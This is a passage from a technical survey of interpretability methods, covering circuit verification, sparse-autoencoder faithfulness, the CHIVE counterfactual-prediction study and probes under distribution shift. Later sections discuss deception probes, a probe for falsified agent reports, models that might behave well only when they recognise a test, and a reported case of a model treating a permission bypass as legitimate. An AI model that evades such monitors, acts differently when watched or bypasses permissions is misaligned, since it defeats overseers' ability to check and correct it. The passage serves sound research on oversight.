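Causal abstraction goes further by requiring a small model of how the parts combine. The XOR network might answer 1 when either pair contributes 1, or only when both do. Ordinary runs on the four inputs cannot separate these explanations, because the pairs always contribute equal amounts. We can separate them by running the network on (0, 0) but giving h₁ and h₂ the values they have on (0, 1). The score is then 1 and the network answers 1, so the "either" explanation is right.

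The "either" explanation passes every such test on the four inputs. But it treats the two pairs as duplicates, and they differ on (0.5, 0.5), where one contributes 0 and the other 1. The full mathematical form of causal abstraction can require agreement on every input, but researchers who test it on a large model check only a sample.

### Simplified models that match only on familiar inputs

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, tested how far such agreement extends. They trained two-layer transformers with one attention head per layer on sequences of nested brackets, with 20 types of bracket and at most ten levels of nesting. At test time, the models had to predict closing brackets at least ten positions away from the matching opening brackets.

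The trained models resembled an algorithm a person might write. The first layer computes the nesting depth at each position, and the second attends to the most recent bracket that is still open. Friedman and colleagues made two simpler descriptions of the second layer from the vectors that determine its attention on 1,000 training sequences. One kept only the few directions in which these vectors varied most, and the other replaced each vector with the centre of the nearest cluster.

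With only four directions, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar patterns of opening and closing brackets. On unfamiliar patterns the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified model often differed from it. Anyone who relied on the simplified model would have underestimated how well the original generalised.

A third simplification, which gave all the attention to the single highest-scoring position and used no data, led to the opposite mistake. It matched the original model except on nesting deeper than the model had seen in training, where the original was right about 75% of the time and the simplified model did slightly better. This kind of error is more dangerous for a safety check, because the simplified model succeeds on some inputs where the original fails.

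Friedman and colleagues also trained larger models to predict the next character in Java code, then tested them on code with deeper nesting and on JavaScript, PHP and Go. The simplified models again matched the original models less closely on unfamiliar code. The gaps tended to be larger for predictions that depend on using one feature precisely, such as matching a bracket, than for predictions supported by many nearby clues.

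One reason for such gaps is that the directions with the most variation are not always the ones that matter. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) shows this in a small network that had learned an easy feature and a hard one. Keeping the top two directions preserved the easy feature perfectly, but accuracy on the hard feature stayed at chance until at least four were kept. A feature that is rarely needed for the sampled inputs will usually vary little across them, so this kind of simplification is likely to drop it.

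### Several circuits for one behaviour

The XOR network above has two circuits because its two pairs of units do the same job on the four inputs. Trained networks can also have several circuits. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) examines a network trained on XOR that is small enough to test every possible circuit. Each circuit was run as a separate network, and 85 had perfect accuracy on the validation data. The units in each of these 85 circuits could be read as logic gates in an average of 535.8 consistent ways, which makes about 45,500 combinations of circuit and reading.

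Starting from the algorithm does not single out one explanation either. The paper lists 56 formulas for XOR that use AND, OR and NOT with a depth of at most three. A researcher who picks one and looks for it in the network still has to justify choosing it over the others.

If several circuits all match the full network on one kind of input, testing them on more inputs of that kind won't help to choose between them. For someone who only wants to predict the network's outputs, the choice matters only when the circuits disagree on an input that could occur in use.

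The circuits found in language models also vary with the examples used to find them. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which a standard method found markedly different circuits after researchers paraphrased the prompts that defined the behaviour.

### Replacement networks on reworded text

Sparse autoencoders have similar problems. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, cite evidence that two autoencoders trained on the same model and data learn different features. They also cite a finding that autoencoders get similar interpretability scores whether the model is trained or has random weights. A readable list of features is therefore weak evidence that the model uses them.

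Attribution graphs depend on replacement networks too. Such a graph traces how features influence one another, and finally the output, on a single prompt. Researchers usually add a correction for the replacement network's errors on that prompt, so that the traced network reproduces the model exactly. The correction differs from prompt to prompt, so an exact match on one prompt is no evidence of a match on another. Ladner and Althoff object that correcting individual inputs partly defeats the purpose of finding the model's actual mechanism.

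#### Overlap of the top features

Ladner and Althoff tested sparse autoencoders and transcoders for five open-weight models, the largest with 2.6 billion parameters. They took sentences from Wikipedia, chose one word with many meanings from each, and changed only the text before that word. The changes ranged from replacing one word with a synonym to a complete rewrite by a language model.

For each sentence and layer, they recorded the model's activations at the chosen word in all the paraphrases and found the smallest box containing them. They then searched the box for the point that most changed the list of the 20 most active features. They measured the overlap between two lists as the number of features in both divided by the number in either.

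For boxes built from single synonym swaps, the overlap in the worst layer ranged from 0.27 (about 8 of 20 features shared) for GPT-2's autoencoder to 0.70 (about 16 of 20) for its transcoder. For complete rewrites, it ranged from 0.05 to 0.38, or about 2 to 11 shared features.

A box contains many points that mix coordinates from different paraphrases, and there may be no sentence that produces them, so these figures do not show what happens when a user swaps a synonym. In the paper's opening example, "somebody" replaces "someone" in a request to culture a laboratory sample. Four of the top eight features for the original sentence relate to biology, and all four disappear at a point that the search found inside the box. The paper does not show that they also disappear for the reworded sentence.

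Low overlap can also be correct, because GPT-2 changes its most likely next token in 21% of the smallest paraphrases, and a faithful replacement network should reflect those changes. A replacement that always showed the same features would score a perfect 1, so a high score doesn't prove faithfulness.

#### Delta-equivalence

Ladner and Althoff therefore define faithfulness separately. A sparse autoencoder is δ-equivalent to the model on a set of activations if no coordinate of its reconstruction is off by more than δ at any point in the set. For a transcoder, no coordinate of its output may differ by more than δ from the output of the feed-forward block it replaces.

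Proving such a limit involves building a network that computes the difference and asking a verifier to bound it over the whole box. Repeating this with different values of δ finds the smallest δ the verifier can prove. The median time was about 1.4 minutes per sentence and layer on a laptop. Searching the box for points where the difference is large gives a lower limit on the true maximum.

In an early layer of GPT-2, the verifier proved a δ below 1 for the autoencoder, which is about as large as the changes that adversarial inputs cause in the model's own activations. Both limits rise in later layers, so loose bounds do not fully explain the growing error. A replacement counts as faithful if δ is "sufficiently small", but the definition sets no threshold, and later layers could amplify even a small error.

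The researchers then retrained an autoencoder for layer 6 with a penalty on the size of the verified error set. This cut the certified bound by about 90% and reduced the average number of active features from 74 to 14. They also report that the volume of the error set shrank by a factor of about 10⁷⁷⁹. This figure adds little to the 90% result, because cutting each side of a 768-dimensional box by 90% shrinks its volume by a factor of 10⁷⁶⁸.

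Even after retraining, the median bound was about 50, while the boxes had a median radius of 0.69. Two activations in a typical box therefore differ by at most about 1.4 in any coordinate, far less than the certified error. A bound this large does not show that the autoencoder can tell the paraphrases apart, although the true error may be smaller, and one badly reconstructed coordinate is enough to make δ large.

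Retraining made the bound worse close to the original sentence. When every box had a radius of 0.01, the median bound rose from 11 to 30, but at a radius of 0.1 it fell from 320 to 95.

The verifier can also prove that a feature stays in the top 20. It computes the range of each feature's activity over the box, and a feature passes if fewer than 20 others could reach its lowest value. Only two or three of the 20 features passed, even after retraining. More may stay in the top 20 throughout the box, since the test assumes that all the other features can reach their maximums at the same time.

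#### From one layer to the whole model

Each proof covers one layer and one box, and Ladner and Althoff build each box separately, using recorded activations. They do not prove that the activations for every paraphrase in a defined set stay inside the boxes, so those for a new paraphrase may fall outside. To fix this, they propose proving that each block's outputs stay within the next block's box. At layer 6 of GPT-2, the boxes are still about five times too small for this.

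The method extends to larger replacement networks. For an autoencoder with 131,072 features, trained on a Llama model with 1.2 billion parameters, the median certified bound in layer 1 was 0.23 for single synonym swaps and 1.9 for complete rewrites. For complete rewrites, however, there were 131,037 features that the verifier could not classify as active or inactive. Even a perfectly accurate certificate would not show that the feature list is complete, because the model may represent something unsafe for which the replacement has no feature.

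### Circuits with a proof of agreement

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* applies verification to circuits instead. It defines two guarantees:

- A circuit is input-robust if its output stays within a tolerance δ of the full network's for every input in a ball around each of the chosen examples. The activity outside the circuit is fixed, for example at zero.
- A circuit is patching-robust if its output on each chosen example stays within δ of the full network's, whatever values the other components take from runs on inputs in a given region.

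To check the first guarantee, the software places the circuit beside a copy of the full network and feeds both the same input. A verifier then tries to prove that their outputs never differ by more than δ. To check the second, the software feeds the full network a separate input and uses the resulting activity for the parts outside the circuit. A single query can also check both guarantees.

The search starts with the full network and tries removing each component in turn. It keeps a removal only if the verifier proves that the remaining circuit still meets the guarantee.

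#### Four kinds of minimal circuit

Removing components from a circuit until no single one can be removed without breaking it does not always give the smallest circuit. The paper illustrates this with a network that takes two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, and combines six components by XOR. Component v₁ equals x₂, v₂ and v₃ both equal x₁, v₄ and v₅ both equal the XOR of x₁ and x₂, and v₆ is always 0. The XOR of v₂ through v₆ is always 0, so the network outputs x₂.

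| Kind | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | At least one component is essential | v₁, v₂, v₃, v₄, v₅ |
| Locally minimal | Removing any one component breaks the circuit | v₁, v₂, v₃ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks the circuit | v₂, v₄ |
| Cardinally minimal | No working circuit has fewer components | v₁ |

All four circuits match the network on every possible input, but they give different explanations of how it works. One copies x₂ directly, while another recovers it from x₁ and the XOR. Proving that a circuit matches the network therefore does not identify a unique mechanism.

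If adding components to a working circuit never breaks it, a single pass through the components finds a subset-minimal circuit. The first XOR network in this section does not meet this condition under zero ablation, because h₁ and h₂ together form a working circuit, but adding h₃ makes it fail on (1, 1).

The paper proves that the property holds if the circuit is input-robust and patching-robust, the patching region includes the input region, and combining activity from different runs always gives a state that a single run could produce. The last condition is demanding. The XOR network fails it because h₁ is positive on (1, 0) and h₂ is positive on (0, 1), but no input makes both positive.

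Finding the smallest circuit is harder, as the complexity results suggest. The paper's method looks for small groups of components whose removal breaks the full network. If adding components never breaks a circuit, every working circuit must contain at least one component from each group. No working circuit can therefore be smaller than the smallest set that includes a component from every group. If the verifier confirms that this set works as a circuit, it is a smallest possible one.

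#### Results on image models

The experiments used four small image models. The ordinary search checked agreement on three images per circuit, while the verified search required a proof of agreement throughout a ball around each image. The table gives average circuit sizes and the share of circuits from the ordinary search that also met this requirement.

| Model | Components | Ordinary circuit | Ordinary circuits that passed | Verified circuit | Time for verified search |
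|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 31 | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Colour photographs | 72 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 48 | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Runway images | 8 | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

All the verified circuits passed, but this was guaranteed because the search accepted only removals that the verifier had approved. Most ordinary circuits failed on inputs very close to the images used to find them, and slightly larger circuits avoided this. The ordinary searches took less than a second.

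Patching gave a similar result. Between 33% and 63% of the circuits found with zeros or averages stayed within the tolerance over the whole patching region. The verified circuits were about the same size, but for colour photographs they kept about 66 of the 72 components, so they simplified the network very little.

Verified circuits also explain less as the region grows, because they include more of the network. For handwritten digits, increasing the radius from 0.01 to 0.05 raised the average size of a verified circuit from 15.8 to 28.8 of the 31 units. None of the ordinary circuits passed at the larger radius.

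For the three classifiers, the main experiments compared only the score for the correct class. A circuit could stay within the tolerance and still give a different answer if another class's score rose. In a separate test on digits that compared the top two classes, 73% of ordinary circuits passed. The ordinary circuits averaged 5.2 units and the verified ones 12.0. Both the pass rate and the circuit therefore depend heavily on what counts as agreement.

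### Stability when the dataset changes

Anani and colleagues use a similar name for a different property. They certify whether the search would choose the same components if someone edited the examples, not whether the circuit agrees with the model.

The method can use any existing circuit search. For image models, it makes 1,000 random versions of the dataset, deleting each example with probability 0.6, and runs the search on each version. A component enters the certified circuit if the search selects it more than 95% of the time, with an allowance for sampling error. If the search selects it less than 5% of the time, the method certifies that it is not in the circuit. Components in between are undecided, and the method leaves them out of the circuit.

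An edited example has a 60% chance of being absent from a random version of the dataset, in which case the edit has no effect. One edit can therefore change a component's selection rate by at most 40 percentage points, and two edits by at most 64. A component selected 95% of the time will still be selected more than half the time after one edit, but might not be after two. The default certificate covers one insertion, deletion or substitution, with 99.9% confidence.

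The published theorem is slightly stronger than this argument supports. Under the theorem, a certified component keeps exactly the same status after the edit, but its rate can fall below 95%, which makes it undecided. Suppose the search selects a component whenever at least one of six particular examples is present, giving it a rate of 95.3%. Deleting one of those examples lowers the rate to 92.2%, so the component drops out of the certified circuit. The argument does guarantee that the search would still select it in a majority of the random versions.

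The approach works on much larger models than exact verification does, including standard image classifiers and the smallest GPT-2. Reusing earlier calculations keeps the total time to about 2.4 times that of a single search. On three language tasks, the certified circuits had 38% to 75% fewer connections than ordinary ones, and both kinds were perfectly accurate.

The results on unfamiliar images show why stability and agreement need separate tests. On ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs that are hard for classifiers, the full model was right 7% of the time and the certified circuits were right 94% of the time. The circuits must therefore have disagreed with the model on at least 87% of the images. They may contain useful features, but their outputs do not predict the full model's outputs.

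Even the 94% needs careful interpretation, because the test runs each class's circuit only on images of that class. A circuit that answered "crocodile" to everything would score 100% on crocodiles. Anani and colleagues say the improvement comes from removing misleading features, and their pictures support this in some cases. For example, many of the undecided units for digital watches respond to hands and wrists. Testing each circuit on images of other classes would show how much of the gain comes from a bias towards the expected answer.

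### Checks for someone handed a circuit

1. Get the list of components, the replacement values for everything else, the examples and the measure of agreement. Then reproduce the reported result. Without all four, the claim is too vague to test.
2. Run the circuit and the full model on fresh examples of the same kind. If they agree on all of 1,000 independent examples, the rule of three puts the rate of disagreement below 0.3%, but only for that distribution.
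3. Compare the answers one input at a time, and include inputs that the full model gets wrong. A circuit that corrects the model's mistakes is a poor guide to its failures.
4. Repeat the comparison with zeros, averages and values from other runs in place of the missing activity. If the result changes a lot, find out which components outside the circuit are responsible.
5. Search again with a different order of removal, a different random seed and half of the examples. If this produces another circuit, look for inputs on which the two disagree and run the full model on those.
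6. Change one property of the inputs at a time, such as length, nesting depth, wording or language, and record where agreement starts to fail.
7. If the circuit runs through a replacement network, measure the reconstruction error on each new input. Then put the replacement into the model without any correction for that input, and check whether the output changes.
8. If the network is small enough, use a verifier. Report the region, the tolerance, the number of time-outs and the share of components kept, since a circuit with nearly all the components explains very little.
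9. Use the circuit to predict the model's answers on untried inputs, and write the predictions down before running the model.

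## Predicting answers to new inputs from explanations and internal readings

Researchers can test an explanation, even one that falls short of a complete circuit, by using it to predict a model's answers to untried inputs. Correct predictions are only empirical evidence, but the test works on language models far too large for a verifier. It can also show whether someone who has looked inside a model predicts its answers better than someone who has only read its text.

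### Counterfactual simulatability

Counterfactual simulatability is the degree to which an explanation helps an observer predict a model's outputs on other inputs. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) illustrates it with a model that is asked whether dolphins swim. The model answers "yes" and explains that all aquatic animals swim, so the user expects a "yes" for starfish too. If the model then answers "no", its explanation was misleading, even if "no" is correct.

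In the formal definition from *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023), an observer sees an input x and the model's output and explanation. For a new input x′, the observer either predicts the model's output or declines because the explanation doesn't determine it. A good explanation is general, meaning that it supports predictions about other inputs, and precise, meaning that those predictions match what the model does. Free text needs a looser standard of matching, because someone told that a news summary "should include the key event" can predict its content but not its wording.

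An observer may predict well without the explanation, so the proper baseline is the same observer's predictions from the text alone. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) therefore collects people's predictions before and after they see the explanation, and the improvement is called uplift.

Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, prove a limit on uplift. Let D be some example questions with the model's answers, V its verbal explanation, W the output of an interpretability tool, X a new input and Y the model's answer to it. For the best possible predictors, adding W raises accuracy by at most

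√(I(Y; W | D, V, X) / 2)

I is the information, in nats, that W adds about Y for someone who already has D, V and X. If I is 0.02 nats, W can raise accuracy by at most 10 percentage points. If the tool only repeats information already in the text, the limit is zero.

### CHIVE

In August 2026, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, measured uplift on ordinary chatbot behaviour. Their project, part of the Anthropic Fellows Program, introduced CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), an automated way to find odd behaviour and test what causes it:

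1. The target model answers thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, 30 times each.
2. An investigator model, Claude Opus 4.6, flags unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of the answers to a prompt.
3. The investigator edits the prompt in about 10 to 15 ways. After each edit, the target model answers 30 more times, and another model counts how often the behaviour occurs.
4. A judge model scores how well these experiments support the investigator's explanation.

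An investigator asked Google's Gemma-3-27B to explain a script containing a function called randomNum(max, min). The function picks a random whole number from 0 to max − 1 and adds min, so randomNum(10, 2) returns a number from 2 to 11. In 26 of 30 answers, Gemma gave the wrong range, such as 2 to 9. After the investigator renamed the parameters a and b, only one answer in 30 was wrong. With the names "upper" and "lower", about 57% were wrong. Removing the rest of the script made no real difference, so the misleading names seem to cause the error.

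Karvonen and colleagues scored predictions against the measured effects of the edits rather than assuming the investigator's explanations were correct. Each claim states that an edit changes how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. They labelled a claim true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and left out the cases in between. Leaving this gap is sensible because the difference between two rates based on 30 answers each has a standard error of up to 13 points. After removing vague, confounded and unrepeatable cases, they had 1,294 claims about Gemma.

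#### Three tools, no uplift

A predictor model read the original conversation and a claim, and estimated the probability that the claim was true. The baseline predictor had nothing else. Other predictors could also query one of three tools up to five times:

- An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.
- A natural-language autoencoder writes a description of what an activation represents.
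- A sparse autoencoder lists the most active features, each with a short label.

The table gives each predictor's AUROC, the probability that the predictor rates a randomly chosen true claim above a randomly chosen false one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect predictor scores 1.

| Predictor | Text only | Activation oracle | Natural-language autoencoder | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
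| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any predictor, and two tools made Gemini's predictions clearly worse. Allowing more tool calls did not help, nor did having another model search overnight for better instructions. The result was the same for a smaller target model, Qwen3-8B, with and without written reasoning.

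The predictors did use the tools. In one case, Gemma recommended MiniLM, a model that can't generate text, for building a chatbot. The predictor had to estimate the probability that adding "respond to user questions in natural language" to the prompt would change this recommendation. It lowered its estimate from 0.50 to 0.25 after the natural-language autoencoder's descriptions showed no sign that Gemma distinguished models that can generate text from those that can't. The edit had no effect.

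In another case, Gemma called a tool for the Twitch channel "xqc", which the user had not mentioned. It had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The autoencoder's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the predictor wrongly predicted that changing the default would not matter.

The descriptions usually included both the cause and the behaviour, but almost never the connection between them. Karvonen and colleagues found an explicit statement that the cause produced the behaviour for only three of 479 true claims. The descriptions also made the predictor more likely to expect no effect. Its accuracy rose from 74% to 81% on false claims but fell from 73% to 63% on true ones.

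#### Training models to predict themselves

Karvonen and colleagues also trained two models, one on about 37,000 claims about its own behaviour and the other on about 40,000. They then tested the models on prompts containing a hint, such as the user's opinion in a moral dispute or a professor's supposed answer to an exam question. Each model had to say whether removing the hint would change its answer. The accuracies below are calculated from the published error rates.

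| Model and type of hint | Before training | After training | Claude Opus 4.8, reading the same text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, user's opinion | 50% | 87% | 78% |
| Qwen3-8B, exam answer | 50% | 65% | 83% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, user's opinion | 50% | 56% | 65% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, exam answer | 59% | 72% | 80% |

The training data contained no examples designed for this test, so the improvement is generalisation. On new CHIVE claims, both models came within 0.03 AUROC of Opus. However, a different model trained on the same claims predicted the target's behaviour as well as the target did. The training therefore seems to teach facts about the target's behaviour, and there is no sign that the target uses its own internal state to make its predictions.

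Training the models to write full explanations worked less well. Their explanations helped weak observers but misled strong ones, because they were specific, confident and often wrong.

### Hidden rules with known answers

The causes in CHIVE are mostly visible in the prompt. Zhong and colleagues instead trained 720 small language models to follow hidden rules for decisions such as whether to buy a car. Each input lists ten attributes, and each rule is a decision tree that uses one to four of them. A predictor sees ten decisions and must predict 90 others. Some models also learned to state their true rule, and others to state a false one.

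The table gives the percentage of decisions predicted correctly.

| Extra information | Model not trained to explain | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

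Gradients measure how much a small change to each part of the input would change the answer, and relevance patching refines this idea. Both score an attribute by its effect on the decision. The other tools mainly revealed which attributes the input mentioned and their values, information the predictor could already read in the input.

A stronger baseline removes much of the gain. Zhong and colleagues also tested a simple program that takes a vote among decision trees consistent with the ten examples. Without access to the internals, it scored 77.1% for models not trained to explain and 78.5% for those with false explanations, and the second score almost matches that of relevance patching. The program has the advantage of assuming that the rule is a decision tree, but its scores show that the language-model predictor was not making full use of the examples.

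### Causal mechanisms as predictors of correctness

Huang, Tao and colleagues had clearer success in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025). They predicted whether Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers were correct on five tasks covering symbol manipulation, factual recall, multiple-choice questions and instruction following.

Counterfactual simulation predicts whether a model's answer to a new input is correct. In one task, the model must decide whether an item's price lies between two limits. A model that solves this systematically should compute intermediate facts, such as whether the price is above the lower limit. Researchers first use interventions on familiar inputs to find where the model represents such a fact. They then copy that part of the activations from a new input into runs on several familiar inputs that the model answered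 correctly. If the outputs change as the explanation predicts, the model probably used its usual method on the new input and answered correctly.

The main baselines were the model's confidence, measured by the probability of its output, and a probe, a small classifier trained on activations to separate right answers from wrong ones. On familiar inputs, no method was always best. On the price task, the probe had an AUROC of 0.955, compared with 0.907 for counterfactual simulation. Under distribution shift, counterfactual simulation was best in eight of ten settings, and its average AUROC was 13.84% higher than that of earlier methods. The table shows four of these settings, with the best version of the confidence score.

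| Change to the inputs | Confidence | Probe on the last prompt token | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different currency format in the price task | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| Names from another language in a sentence-completion task | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| Distracting text in multiple-choice questions | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
| Reworded prompts in the instruction task | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.772 |

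This is good evidence that a known mechanism can help to detect errors on unfamiliar inputs. However, the method has to run the model on the new input, so it judges an answer only after the model has produced it. It also needs an existing explanation of how the model does the task, and its advantage was small on multiple-choice questions, where researchers only partly understand the mechanism. The baselines did not include a separate model that reads the question and answer, which could check answers directly on many of these tasks.

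### Reading a model's rule before it meets new inputs

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, predicted how models would behave on unfamiliar inputs using only familiar ones. They trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets. In the training data, a string was either correctly nested or had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets. A model could therefore get every answer right by checking the nesting or just by counting. The two rules disagree on strings such as ")(", which never appeared in training.

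Some models had attention heads that distinguished positions where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones from other positions. Models whose heads did this on familiar strings usually followed the nesting rule on unfamiliar ones. This way of predicting behaviour on unfamiliar inputs also worked for 79 models that learned to turn English statements into questions.

The heads did not always cause the behaviour they predicted. Forcing the model to spread its attention evenly in one type of head made it worse at applying the nesting rule to unfamiliar strings, but doing so in another type made it better. On familiar strings, the intervention reduced accuracy by only 0.6 percentage points on average, so an ablation test limited to those strings would have missed most of the effect.

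A few one-layer models used neither rule on the unfamiliar strings, and their answers depended only on the first bracket. This shortcut would have given many wrong answers on familiar strings, where the models were nearly perfect, so it affected their answers only outside the training distribution. Li and colleagues could recognise these patterns because they had hundreds of models trained on the same task and knew the likely rules, but nobody has a comparable collection of frontier models.

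### Probes under distribution shift

Using a probe requires much less prior knowledge than using a causal mechanism, because a developer only has to supply labelled examples. The probe, usually a linear classifier, may work without anyone understanding what it detects, so its behaviour on new kinds of input is hard to predict.

*A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) tested probes that separate correct from incorrect answers. The separation weakened when the probe had no training examples from the test dataset, and it mostly disappeared when all the training data came from different tasks. Probes trained on each dataset worked well, so the activations still contained the information, but in a different form. The problem was worse for long answers. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that Google's probes for its Gemini models also performed worse on long inputs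 and multi-turn conversations.

More varied training data can help probes generalise to new inputs. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) found that deception probes for Gemma 3 models were fragile after standard training. Probes trained on text in several styles reached an average AUROC of 0.979 to 0.983 on styles absent from their training data.

Changing how the probe represents activations can also help. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) describes each activation by its similarity to the activations of a fixed set of reference inputs. This raised the probe's AUROC from 0.630 to 0.753 when it moved from one set of mathematics problems to another. On a different monitoring task, however, probes using this method averaged 0.779, while standard probes averaged 0.783.

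*Legible Failures* (2026) tested probes that detect when a model has mixed up which fact belongs to which person or object in its prompt. Without retraining, the probes beat the models' own confidence by an average of 0.100 across three kinds of shift, but the paper also reports that they did worse than confidence for one model.

AUROC can make a probe look more useful than it is, because it averages over all possible alarm thresholds. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsified reports by AI agents had an AUROC of 0.979. With the threshold set to flag 2% of neutral turns, it caught 56.8% of the cases. At 1%, it caught only 18.9%, and would still raise 10,000 false alarms per million neutral turns.

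The agent in that test was a Gemini model, but the probe used activations from another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed a record of what the agent had done. The result shows that the record contained signs of falsification, which a classifier reading the text might also have found.

### Designing a held-out experiment

If a developer tests whether an internal reading helps to predict when a chatbot will refuse a request, splitting the prompts at random may put near-copies of the same request in both the training and the test data. A tool that has memorised the request will then seem to predict the refusal. It is safer to reserve whole topics, templates or tasks for the test. CHIVE keeps at most five prompts that start with the same 100 characters, and its evaluation leaves out 286 prompts that also occur in the training data.

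The wording of a prompt can also give away its label. If every harmful prompt contains the word "bomb", a probe can succeed without detecting anything about the model's processing. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) therefore argues that any new probe should be compared with a text-only classifier on prompts whose words don't give the label away. In CHIVE, a language model that had not seen the results wrote the descriptions of edits, so their wording could not reveal the right answer.

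The text-only predictor should have the same capability, examples and time to think as the predictor with the tool. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found that a language model given only the input text could do well on some earlier tests of tools that describe activations. High scores on those tests were therefore not evidence that the tools had extracted any information from the activations. Another useful control is to supply activations from an unrelated model. If the score stays the same, the tool is not using information specific to the target model.

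Researchers must choose the layer, threshold and probe before the final test. If they try 20 worthless probes on the same 50 yes-or-no examples, the best one will be right about 63% of the time by luck. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) sets aside separate examples for choosing the probe that works best on average. It also reports the best probe for each dataset after trying them all, but labels this an oracle result because a user would not know in advance which probe to pick.

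The tool also must not run the experiment whose result it is supposed to predict. For this reason, Karvonen and colleagues banned tools that change the prompt or the activations. Finally, the test needs enough cases. If a tool changes 12% of the predictions on 1,294 claims, chance alone can produce a net gain or loss of two percentage points.

### Questions that behaviour cannot settle

One of CHIVE's co-authors calls the experiment a fair test and its result a reason to have less confidence in the tools. But in the discussion of *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, they argue that it did not test the strongest case for interpretability. CHIVE can only include behaviour that changes when the prompt is edited, which favours methods that use only inputs and outputs. Internal readings should matter most where those methods fail. For example,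 a model might refrain from serious harm because it recognises a test, and nobody may be able to build a test realistic enough to fool it. A model might also give answers with flaws too subtle for people to notice, while representing internally that the answers are flawed.

The opposing view is that predicting held-out behaviour is the only neutral way to judge an explanation, because nobody can check it against the true cause. Li and colleagues defend the milder view that interpretations should be judged by both causal tests and prediction on unseen inputs. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) also treats such prediction as a goal, but describes detecting failures to generalise as a remaining significant challenge.

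The disagreement depends on whether success on questions with checkable answers carries over to questions whose answers can't be checked. Tools like those in CHIVE had done well in auditing games, where investigators look for a behaviour that researchers have trained into a model. In one game, the model had to keep a word secret, and investigators could find it by looking for concepts that were active in the model but absent from the conversation. They might find a model's unspoken suspicion of being tested in the same way, whereas the causes in CHIVE were usually already in the prompt. But narrow training can leave unusually obvious traces, so these games may be too easy.

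Two explanations that predict the same answers on every input anyone can construct will get the same score on a prediction test, even if one describes a trustworthy model and the other a model that would cause harm given a real opportunity. This makes prediction a poor final test for the most serious risks, but tools should still have to pass it where a test is possible.

Some defenders value the tools mainly for suggesting hypotheses that people can check. Karvonen and colleagues examined four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had suggested the cause of a behaviour. They gave two older Claude models only a description of the behaviour, and the models named the same cause within their first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts.

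Claims about what a model believed often imply a prediction. For example, Anthropic has reported in its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models, that a model viewed bypassing its permissions as legitimate. In their blog post about CHIVE, Karvonen and colleagues point out that this is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed them without that belief. They recommend treating such causal claims as suggestive until an experiment that changes the prompt or the activations confirms them. They also note that most case studies in system cards lack a comparison with someone who read only the transcript, so readers can't tell how much the internal reading added.

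## Estimating average behaviour without samples or proof

Researchers can score a prediction about a model only on inputs they can run. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants to calculate a network's average behaviour from its weights instead, so that the result also covers inputs too rare to appear in a test. The calculation gives a heuristic estimate, without the certainty of a proof or the confidence level of a random sample.

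### The presumption of independence

ARC considers proof unworkable for large networks because a proof has to rule out every unwanted interaction between their parts, and it is very hard to prove that structure is absent. For example, the digits of π look random, and hardly anyone doubts that one in ten is a 0, but no one has proved it. The output of some cryptographic hash functions, which scramble data, also looks random, but no one has proved that it lacks structure.

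In such cases there is usually a short informal argument. For example, if we treat the digits of π as uniformly random, the best guess for the share of 0s is 1/10. Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu tried to make this kind of reasoning systematic in *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022). They start by treating quantities as unrelated until someone points out a connection.

Suppose each of two conditions is true for 10% of inputs. With no other information, the estimate is that both are true for 1%. If it turns out that the first condition always brings about the second, the estimate rises to 10%. Unlike the conclusion of a valid proof, an estimate of this kind can change with each new fact. ARC calls the argument behind the estimate a heuristic explanation.

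Interpretability researchers already reason without proof. In one image classifier, a unit that detects curves feeds a later unit that also detects curves, and the weights between them look as expected. To prove anything about the later unit, researchers would have to show that no other unit cancels the signal from the first. In practice, they assume that none does unless somebody finds one.

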